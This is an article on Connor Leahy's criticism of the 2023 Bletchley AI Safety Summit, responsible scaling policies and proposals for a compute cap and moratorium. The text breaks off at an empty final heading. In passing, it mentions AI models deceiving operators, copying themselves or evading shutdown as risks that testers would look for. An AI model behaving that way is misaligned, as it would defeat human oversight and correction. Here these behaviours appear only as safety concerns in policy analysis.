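# Connor Leahy's criticism of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

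## What the summit agreed, and who Connor Leahy is

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre near London. Ministers and officials met with academics, campaigners and the heads of the largest AI companies. They agreed a joint declaration, a plan for governments to test new AI models, a scientific report and further summits. Around the same time, the UK founded a testing institute and got the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Observers disagree about whether the summit restrained AI developers or only recorded governments' concern about them.

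Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, expressed mixed views of the summit, though he usually appears in that dispute as a critic of its outcome. About two weeks beforehand he warned that AI companies were trying to capture the summit, yet on its opening day he praised the UK for convening it, as Perrigo reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023).

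The guest list was short. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, wrote in early October that there would be around 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) afterwards put the number at approximately 150 representatives.

The summit's subject was frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a more capable model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding term, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Everything the companies agreed to was a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise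 that no law obliges a company to keep. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation or provoke legislation, but it faces no penalty for the breach itself.

### Leahy before the summit

Leahy, a German-American researcher and entrepreneur, came to AI safety through building language models. In 2019, while a student, he built a setup in his dorm room to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, the full version of which OpenAI was then withholding. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The group set out to replicate GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and to release its work openly. GPT-J-6B, which the group released in June 2021, was then the largest open-source model of the GPT-3 type. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

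Leahy signed two public appeals in 2023. The first, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, a one-sentence statement in May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the second. On paper, then, Leahy and the heads of the companies he criticised already agreed that the danger was among the most serious, but they disagreed about what to do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both Conjecture and EleutherAI as confirmed attendees.

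### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a common text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China were among them. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

The countries wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They thought this harm could come from people misusing a model on purpose or from failures of control, in which a system does not act as humans intended. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. Neither AGI nor extinction appears in the text, although the company heads had signed a statement in May that used the word "extinction".

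The countries said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. In practice, the Declaration requires little of them. The countries "encourage" all relevant actors to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which leaves each developer to judge what its context allows. The Declaration sets no level of capability at which a company must stop, names no body to check compliance and fixes no date by which a government must legislate. The governments also committed themselves to little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", while accepting that national approaches might differ, and they recognised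 the importance of regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". The only future date in the original text is 2024, the year in which they looked forward to meeting again.

So the Declaration placed no new limit on any developer. Its achievement was diplomatic, in that the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger, which later agreements could build on.

### The testing agreement

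The first attempt to build on it came the next day, in a smaller session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session, lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent, though both companies were on the summit's attendee list. The agreement therefore covered no Chinese developer.

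The plan was for governments and companies to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for abilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its own country, under its own laws. It would plan to share the results with other countries where the model would be used, as far as was safe. Eight of the ten company names belong to American firms, so the US appears to have had the leading role in most of this testing. Countries where a model was used but not developed kept their existing powers to protect their citizens.

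The joint statement is cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together, and the governments "plan" to invest in testing, to collaborate and to develop shared standards "in due course". No company commits in it to handing over a model. The UK government made a stronger claim in its summary as chair, reporting that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models and had committed to letting the new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. Anyone who wants to hold a company to what it agreed at Bletchley has to rely on that summary more than on the joint statement.

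Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the result a "historic agreement". He said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* described the agreement as "currently voluntary" and reported his view that binding requirements would probably be necessary but that it was better for now to move quickly without laws. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK government's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

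Part of the agreement also predated the summit. On 12 June 2023 Sunak had announced, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The November agreement was wider, naming ten companies instead of three and involving a group of governments instead of one. It was also clearer about timing, since "early or priority" access need not come before a model's public release. But it was weaker in one respect, because the companies had promised access in June and the word "access" does not appear in the November statement. When Perrigo covered the announcement for TIME, Sunak had not explained how, or whether, the new agreement differed from the old one.

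Nobody had settled the level of access either. In June, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the three companies had pledged to share. In November, as Perrigo reported, Sunak did not comment on whether governments would receive the models' weights or only access through an interface (an API). The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and are in effect the model itself. A tester who has them can run the model on government machines, retrain it to see whether its safeguards can be removed, and examine its inner workings, while a tester with an ordinary interface can only send questions and read the answers, on the company's servers and terms. The joint statement also does not specify how long testers would get before a release, whether a company had to wait for their findings, or what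 would happen if they found something dangerous.

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced on 26 October and launched on 2 November, would do this testing for the UK. The government formed it by turning its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team it had announced in April, into a permanent organisation, and kept the same chair, Ian Hogarth. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute already had agreements to work with its planned American counterpart and with the government of Singapore. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

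The AI Safety Institute was the most substantial result of the summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said it had put £100 million into the taskforce and would maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the need persisted. It justified the spending on the grounds that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Early tests would cover a model's usefulness to criminals and weapon-makers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and signs that it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

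The same paper shows that the institute had little power despite its funding. The institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe, it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and its evaluations were not tests that a model could pass or fail. It could issue warnings, but ministers or companies would have to act on them. Its access to the laboratories also seems to have been unsettled, because the UK government wrote only that it "will seek" to have the companies extend their June promise from the taskforce to the institute.

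### The scientific report and the later summits

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it, with a panel of national representatives to advise him. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists 29 countries and the EU as supporters, including Mexico, which is not listed in the Declaration. Bengio and his colleagues were only to summarise existing research and were not to make recommendations on policy or regulation. The full report, titled International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025 with contributions from 100 experts. It gave governments a common body of evidence but did not oblige them to act on it.

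South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later. The UK government recorded that "multiple participants", whom it did not name, thought the voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Others suggested that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, or should test models early in training. Any of these measures would have restrained developers, but the participants put them off to later summits.

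### The companies' safety policies

The summit's remaining product was a set of safety policies from leading AI companies. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, requested them in September, and the companies published them on 27 October, before the summit opened. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the ministers' report to Parliament two weeks later, adds Inflection. The request covered nine areas, including the security of model weights, vulnerability reporting and the labelling of AI-generated material.

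The first item on the list was what the UK government called "responsible capability scaling", more commonly known as a responsible scaling policy, which is a company's own set of rules tying the building of stronger models to safety measures. Under the method the government described, a developer first decides what level of risk it will not accept, such as a model that makes serious cyberattacks significantly more likely. It then defines that threshold using observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The developer commits in advance to particular safeguards for each threshold, and pauses development or release if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The government admitted that the science of evaluation was too young to supply tests that would reliably detect every risk, and it advised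 companies to set their thresholds conservatively and to draw on other evidence too.

Anthropic had published such a policy on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the UK, the company highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". This is a real commitment, but Anthropic set the condition for pausing or delaying and could change it.

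The government did not try to change that. It presented its paper as a list of options and said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Some of the people who had developed the idea thought this could only be a beginning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been advising on such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it argued that their wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

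## Leahy's warning before the summit, and the case against it

Leahy made his main criticism of the summit in an interview that the Guardian published online on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the event opened. In *Sunak's global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss*, he accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He said that responsible scaling, the approach they favoured, let politicians claim to have acted when "the actual policy is nothing". He also said that developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% should not be building the technology. These claims can be true or false independently, since companies can write weak policies without capturing a summit, and a developer may be wrong to build dangerous AI however good its policy is.

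Leahy used capture to mean that heads of government were about to agree a style of regulation that would let companies go on developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked, as Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the print version, *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*. Some evidence supports this. METR, then called ARC Evals, had proposed responsible scaling policies, and by October the government had put the idea on the summit's list of discussion topics. Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the support. An idea developed by a company and its advisers therefore reached an international agenda within weeks of the company adopting it. This shows influence, but not that the companies talked governments out of anything stricter. On 26 October, after readers complained, METR also revised its page to make clear that it had designed the policies as a first step for laboratories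 and did not mean them to replace regulation.

The government replied to Leahy that the summit would begin a "global conversation". Sunak explained the plan more fully in a speech on 26 October, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, presenting the summit as the international half of a programme and the AI Safety Institute as the domestic half. He said Britain could not act alone because AI "does not respect borders". This is a fair reason not to expect binding rules from a first meeting, but it does not answer Leahy's complaint about what the companies would be free to do in the meantime.

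The 10–25% figure appears to come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, cite him as putting the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe" in that range. Leahy's allies at ControlAI later exaggerated this estimate. Their *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says all the major laboratories have admitted that AGI has a 10–25% chance of wiping out humanity, but the estimate was one executive's and referred to a catastrophe, not necessarily extinction.

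### The campaign for a moratorium

Leahy and colleagues launched the campaign ControlAI (then "Control AI") that October, shortly before the summit. He told the Guardian that he wanted a complete moratorium on developing AGI, and the campaign urged policymakers to impose one. Its immediate target was the responsible scaling policy, which it regarded as permission to build ever stronger models, presented as caution. ControlAI has since focused on superintelligence, meaning systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it asks supporters to press lawmakers to prevent the development of such systems.

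Leahy also discussed the coming summit in a London Futurists podcast episode, *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* (2023), released on 25 October. On the afternoon of 31 October he spoke at a public meeting that Conjecture and the Existential Risk Observatory organised at Wilton Hall, next door to Bletchley Park. According to the programme in London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, he was to reply to Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, before a panel discussion that included Andrea Miotti, then Conjecture's head of strategy and governance.

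He explained his reasoning more fully in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers argue about policy. Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only that name, wrote that in "a saner world" all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that if it did not, there was a greater than 10% chance that everyone would die. They accused supporters of scaling policies of "safety-washing" the race to AGI. They also complained that once respected safety researchers had endorsed a way to continue, politicians could dismiss anyone who wanted to stop as an extremist.

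### How Anthropic's policy worked

One way to check the claim that "the actual policy is nothing" is to read the first policy that a major AI company published, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). It covers only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. It sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, judging that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but none likely to cause a catastrophe.

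A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. The company promised to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method.

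Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model trained with one unit of effective compute barely passes as safe, the next test comes at four units and the danger should not begin until about six, so the company should catch the model in time. This depends on the tests measuring the right abilities.

After a positive test, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense, before it trains the model any further. Before it releases the model, leading experts must spend many hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and fail. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one and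 resumes training. If the model is close to the danger threshold, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive described this as an "if-then structure" and called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Leahy's "nothing" is wrong about the document, which contains specific and potentially expensive promises. It is more accurate about the politicians, his actual target, because a government that endorsed a policy like this would not have required anything of anyone.

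### Five objections to voluntary policies

In their October paper, Miotti and Akash Wasil, both of ControlAI, criticized such policies on five grounds: the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, nobody enforces them, the necessary safeguards do not exist, companies need not say how they would respond to a dangerous model, and the tests are inadequate.

The complaint about responses is the weakest, at least against Anthropic, which had described its response for level 3 in some detail. The complaint about enforcement is stronger, because Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company, provided it published the change before acting on it. The company had issued a third version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) by February 2026. Miotti and Wasil also objected that a company could break its policy whenever it judged a competitor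 dangerous enough. METR had suggested such a clause for a company that had exhausted every other way of reducing the danger, and wanted any company invoking it to admit openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's version was narrower. The company envisaged loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

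Anthropic conceded much of the argument about tests and safeguards. It wrote that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do, and that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. Anthropic expected that models at roughly level 4 could evade shutdown in the real world or become the main source of danger in a field such as biological weapons. A participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the document an "IOU" on the most important questions, which is fair because the policy was vaguest about the more dangerous models that worried Leahy.

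The two sides differ most on the burden of proof. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company may keep building until a test finds danger. Miotti and Wasil wanted the company to stop until it could show that its model was safe, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must. They cited an American rule under which a reactor may raise nearby residents' cancer risk by no more than 0.1%. But AI developers cannot calculate such a number, as reactor designers can. Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and Miotti and Wasil agreed that experts did not know how to supply it. Requiring that evidence in 2023 would therefore have banned, in effect, any model the requirement covered.

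### What Miotti and Wasil proposed instead

Leahy is not an author of the paper, but it came from his company and his campaign and is the closest thing to a detailed version of his demand. It first proposes a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to work on AGI. Its researchers would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and would build more powerful systems only once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely.

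Everyone else would face a cap on the computation used to train a model. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and *Taking control* recommends an initial limit of 10^24. Miotti and Wasil described this as around the size of ChatGPT, so companies could not have trained anything much larger than a product the public was already using. They also proposed a lower limit, called the danger threshold. A company that wanted to train a model between the danger threshold and the cap would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low. Nothing would change below the danger threshold, where the great majority of AI development takes place.

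They chose computing power because it is easy to see. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, and only a few data centres had enough of them. But a cap on computation limits a model's ability only indirectly. Researchers keep finding methods that get more from the same number of operations, so a limit that was safe one year could be too loose a few years later, and MAGIC would have to keep revising it.

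Governments would also build what the paper calls a "kill switch": officials who monitor the risks, a direct line to the developers and the companies that supply their computing power, and the authority to halt a training run or withdraw a product. Governments would hold drills every few months. In one suggested drill, the government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes to check that this could be done.

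The timetable was very fast. One leading country, the US or the UK, would impose a national cap immediately. Other countries would see a draft treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would have signed it within a year. MAGIC would use sanctions and limits on chip exports to pressure countries that refused. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provided a draft in November. Miotti and Wasil pointed to YouGov polls in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 78% supported a "global watchdog". Those figures suggest that the public was sympathetic, although ControlAI was one of the sources for them. They do not show that the US and Chinese governments would hand their most valuable technology to a common institution.

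Miotti and Wasil also said in advance how they would grade the summit. They would consider it insufficient if governments endorsed voluntary measures and let scaling continue, and adequate if everyone present acknowledged that continued frontier AI development posed a risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit that development. An excellent result would include concrete limits and a commitment to end the race to AGI.

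### The defence of scaling policies

Three researchers defended responsible scaling policies at length that October, and two had an interest to declare. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Paul Christiano had done much of the thinking behind the approach.

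Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, welcomed public pressure for a pause but thought its advocates had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could write that condition into a scaling policy. He also argued that companies will more readily promise to give up a future model than a present one. He saw voluntary commitments as the route to binding rules, because governments find it much easier to impose a standard on the remaining companies once most have accepted it.

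Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, estimated that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, because signs of danger would probably appear first. He did not think that was enough, and wrote that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for law. He thought a lasting global pause, enforced by governments and covering chip production, would reduce the risk further. He was much less sure about a pause in the West alone, because development might move to countries with laxer rules, while chips piled up that would speed up progress once the pause ended.

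Karnofsky (2023) was blunter in *We're not ready*, writing that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. But he expected a campaign for a pause to produce something partial and perhaps harmful, such as a ban full of loopholes, which only cautious developers would obey. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that people who doubted the danger could also accept, since the policies would require developers to stop only if tests found a danger. He admitted that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, which Leahy also feared.

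Leahy and Gabe had accused such people of hiding their real views, and called Christiano's silence "the loudest silence". They said this was lying because it led others to believe something false. One reader replied that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as someone who would prefer a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15. The reader was right that this is not lying, but Leahy and Gabe were right about some of the views they suspected. Christiano and Karnofsky both wrote that in an ideal world the safest course, or their preferred one, would be to pause at once. A minister who had heard only that leading safety researchers supported responsible scaling would not have guessed that.

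### If one developer stops, and if all of them do

Leahy's remaining claim is that a developer who believes in a 10–25% risk should not build. The companies usually reply that stopping would only leave the field to less careful rivals. METR has described that possibility as one way scaling policies themselves could backfire. A small calculation shows how much the effect of stopping depends on whether one company stops or all of them do.

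As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five companies are building frontier AI and each has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96^5, or 18.5%, which is within the range Leahy cited.

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five continue | 18.5% |
| One stops, and the other four carry on as before | 15.1% |
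| One stops, and the other four speed up, raising their risk to 5% each | 18.5% |
| One adopts a policy that cuts its own risk tenfold | 15.4% |
| All five adopt such a policy | 2.0% |
| All five stop | 0% while the halt lasts |

A company that stops alone removes at best 3.4 percentage points of risk. It may remove none if its staff, customers and investors move to rivals and those rivals speed up. This supports the companies' reply on consequences, but it does not refute the moral version of Leahy's claim, that nobody may impose a risk of this size on other people merely because others are doing the same.

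The same arithmetic counts against relying on one company's scaling policy. Even if Anthropic's policy had achieved the full tenfold reduction that Christiano hoped for, the total would have fallen only to 15.4%, slightly higher than if the company had stopped. Large reductions require every developer to act, and no company can ensure that by making a promise. Each has a commercial reason to continue while the others hold back. Only governments can remove that reason, which is the argument for an enforced moratorium and for making scaling policies compulsory.

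The choice between those two depends on how well a real moratorium would hold, but the table's 2.0% and 0% both assume perfect compliance. Miotti and Wasil's plan began with one country imposing a cap, for example by executive order. Karnofsky thought a pause by executive order would do harm if the next administration was likely to overturn it and if it left chips and research methods untouched. But he thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs beyond the strongest models of the day would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement.

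## What Leahy, other critics and the government said of the result

On the first day of the summit, Leahy told TIME that the UK had "done something really phenomenal", and he was pleased that so many senior people from governments and companies had come. Perrigo reported that Leahy was impressed by the quality of the discussions and by the nearly unanimous view that countries should work together on the risks. Leahy saw the summit as a place "where the groundwork gets laid", not "where policy gets made in practice".

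Leahy said this on 1 November, a day before the testing agreement, so he was not judging the promise that ministers later presented as a landmark. He was also praising the UK for bringing people together, which is consistent with his statement in October that the companies' safety policies amounted to nothing.

His praise is harder to reconcile with his warning about capture, because someone who feared that companies would take over the meeting might have counted their chief executives' presence against it. He may have decided that the danger had passed, or cared more about what governments might build later. The second explanation fits the context in which Perrigo quoted him. Many people in the industry had dismissed the pause proposed in March as unenforceable, but some delegates saw the summit as a step towards an international framework that could enforce one.

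### ControlAI's claim of influence

ControlAI, Leahy's campaign, was unimpressed that the Declaration left out extinction and that Sunak did not mention it when he closed the summit, according to *On the UK Summit* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

ControlAI has since claimed that its campaign reversed an endorsement of scaling policies and kept one out of the summit's communiqué. It also says that Sunak refused to use the term when expressly asked about it. ControlAI does not name any official who had planned the endorsement or identify the occasion on which Sunak refused.

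ControlAI is right about the Declaration's wording, which does not mention scaling policies. But the UK was more favourable to these policies in the documents it published as chair. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the first day's eight roundtables, shows that Donelan chaired one on how developers should "scale capability responsibly". In her summary, she credited the companies with "significant progress" on their safety policies, including scaling policies, and asked them to improve those policies within months. A day later, in its account of the whole summit, the government wrote that participants had pushed all frontier developers to develop and publish more such policies.

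That amounts to a qualified endorsement. Donelan's summary also called company policies "just the baseline" and said they did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate, which is close to what Leahy wanted ministers to accept. ControlAI may have helped keep a phrase out of one document, but the UK continued to support the policies themselves. A simpler explanation for the omission is that a text that China, the United States and 26 other countries must all accept is likely to lose its details anyway.

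Some of the roundtables came closer to Leahy's demands than the Declaration did. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the one on losing control of AI. Her summary said that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. It raised the possibility of greater restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. The scientists' roundtable, chaired by the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, held that the burden of proof on safety should remain with the companies selling AI. Miotti and Wasil had asked for much the same in October. The summaries were not binding, because the UK published them as chair of the summit rather than as its own policy.

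The result was insufficient on the scale that Miotti and Wasil had published before the summit, because the countries neither acknowledged a risk of extinction nor agreed to limit frontier AI development.

### Leahy's statements in 2024

In TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, an interview from January 2024, shortly before the World Economic Forum in Davos, Leahy again called for a moratorium on the largest training runs. Countries would impose it through a binding international cap on compute. He thought this was feasible because only a few companies could carry out runs that large, and all of them were in law-abiding Western countries.

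He was more optimistic than a year earlier that regulation would happen, because many people had reasoned well about the problem once someone explained it to them. But he was "quite concerned about laws getting passed that have symbolic value" and no effect. He did not mention the summit, and the Bletchley Declaration is not a law, so the remark can't be taken as a verdict on Bletchley.

On 15 April 2024, Leahy spoke on a panel at a London conference with Ian Hogarth, the chair of the AI Safety Institute. According to *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies’* (Pringle, 2024), he said that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions about AI's effects on society as a whole. He compared them to oil companies, which are not responsible for solving climate change. He said governments must stop the damage or make the companies pay for it. This was an argument against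 self-regulation in general, and a shift in emphasis from October 2023, when he had said that developers who believed in a 10–25% risk should stop voluntarily.

Leahy later discussed the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill to hold companies accountable for catastrophic damage, in a podcast interview, *AI, AGI, governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*. He also discussed the need for international safety frameworks, so this interview too was about regulation in general.

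Leahy does not appear to have publicly condemned the Declaration by the end of 2024. His reputation as a critic of the outcome rests on what he said before the summit, what his campaign said afterwards, and his general objection to letting companies regulate themselves.

### Critics who wanted AI development to slow down

Protesters from PauseAI, whose position was the closest to Leahy's, demonstrated outside the gates on the first day. The group wanted a temporary halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. One protester, Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo that polls increasingly showed public support for slowing AI down and that a pause was necessary and achievable.

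Yet PauseAI, like Leahy, welcomed part of the result. According to Mowshowitz, the group considered testing before release a step in the right direction and agreed that the summit was a reason for optimism, but said that governments would eventually have to regulate models before training. The timing matters to people who fear losing control of AI, because a test just before release comes too late if a model can already do harm from inside the company's own computers.

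Mowshowitz thought the summit was much better than no summit, and was willing to call it a success because of the two further meetings. He was disappointed that the countries wrote "catastrophic" rather than "existential" or "extinction", though he had not expected better. He thought the joint statement on testing had almost no substance. A reporter asked Sunak when people should start losing sleep over existential risk, and Sunak said they should not, because experts disagreed about it. Mowshowitz objected that disagreement did not justify being unconcerned.

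He disagreed with Leahy about the companies' safety policies, calling them an "excellent development" because outsiders could compare the published policies, see which company was behaving more responsibly and press for improvements or laws. This is a reasonable defence of publication even if every policy is too weak. Leahy feared that politicians would treat the documents as sufficient.

### Critics of the industry's influence

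Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, used almost the same word as Leahy when she told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", which the summit reflected in many ways. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* that technology executives' financial interest disqualifies them from regulating themselves. Before the summit, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advised the UK government, said that leaving regulation to the companies would be like asking the tobacco industry to stop smoking, according to DW's *AI* (2023). Leahy later made a similar comparison about oil.

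On the eve of the summit, the government gave these critics something to cite when Donelan told technology executives at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, complained that the few civil society groups present were mostly British and American, and that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room.

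The critics meant different things by industry influence. Leahy feared that companies would escape limits on what they could build, while others feared that large companies would obtain rules only they could afford to follow. Lewis Liu, who ran the machine learning company Eigen Technologies, told The Next Web (2023) that start-ups were afraid large firms would use the summit to regulate away open-source AI and shut out competitors. Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford marketing professor, saw the agreement and President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that week, as the product of a successful year of lobbying. He wrote that governments were now requiring approval before companies could release products, but governments gained no power at Bletchley to approve or block a release.

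The difference matters because the remedies conflict. Liu wanted to protect open-source developers and smaller firms. Leahy's compute cap would stop any developer, whatever its size, from building systems beyond a fixed size, and Miotti and Wasil's plan would give a single international body a monopoly on AGI research. Someone worried about concentrated power could consider that monopoly worse than the market it would replace.

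### Critics who put present harms first

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told The Next Web that there was no scientific evidence that AI was on a path towards having a will of its own, or that such a path existed. She considered job automation, discrimination and environmental damage more urgent. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations had called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak, saying it concentrated on speculative risks, excluded workers and let large technology firms dominate. At a separate event the day before the summit, Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, said that talk of extinction helps developers evade responsibility for harm they are already doing.

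These critics agreed with Leahy that the companies had too much say, but they disagreed with him about the danger. He thought politicians had taken extinction too lightly, while they thought the subject should not have dominated the meeting. Birhane's explanation also fits Leahy badly. He ran an AI company, but someone trying to evade responsibility would be unlikely to ask governments to halt the industry's most advanced work, as he did.

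The complaint that the summit neglected nearer-term risks was stronger before it than after. Kak said the organisers seemed to have widened the scope late in the process to include these risks, and she welcomed the change. One of the roundtables dealt with elections, crime and inequality, and the countries listed fairness, privacy and bias in the Declaration. Two of the Oxford academics who commented on the result disagreed about how broad it was. Brent Mittelstadt thought the organisers had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, while John Tasioulas thought the countries had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Tasioulas's view is closer to the text of the Declaration. Mittelstadt's other objection still holds, since nobody at Bletchley agreed to regulate the harms that researchers had already documented.

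Leahy later moved some way towards this group. In January 2024 he proposed that politicians start by outlawing deepfakes, AI-generated images that included sexual pictures of women and girls made without their consent. He wanted everyone who develops, distributes or hosts a deepfake system to be liable, as well as its users. ControlAI campaigned on the same issue from December 2023 to June 2024. Leahy's reasons still differed from Wachter's, because he hoped that politicians who had dealt with deepfakes might then be able to deal with AGI, which he considered worse.

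### Critics who expected no effect on regulation

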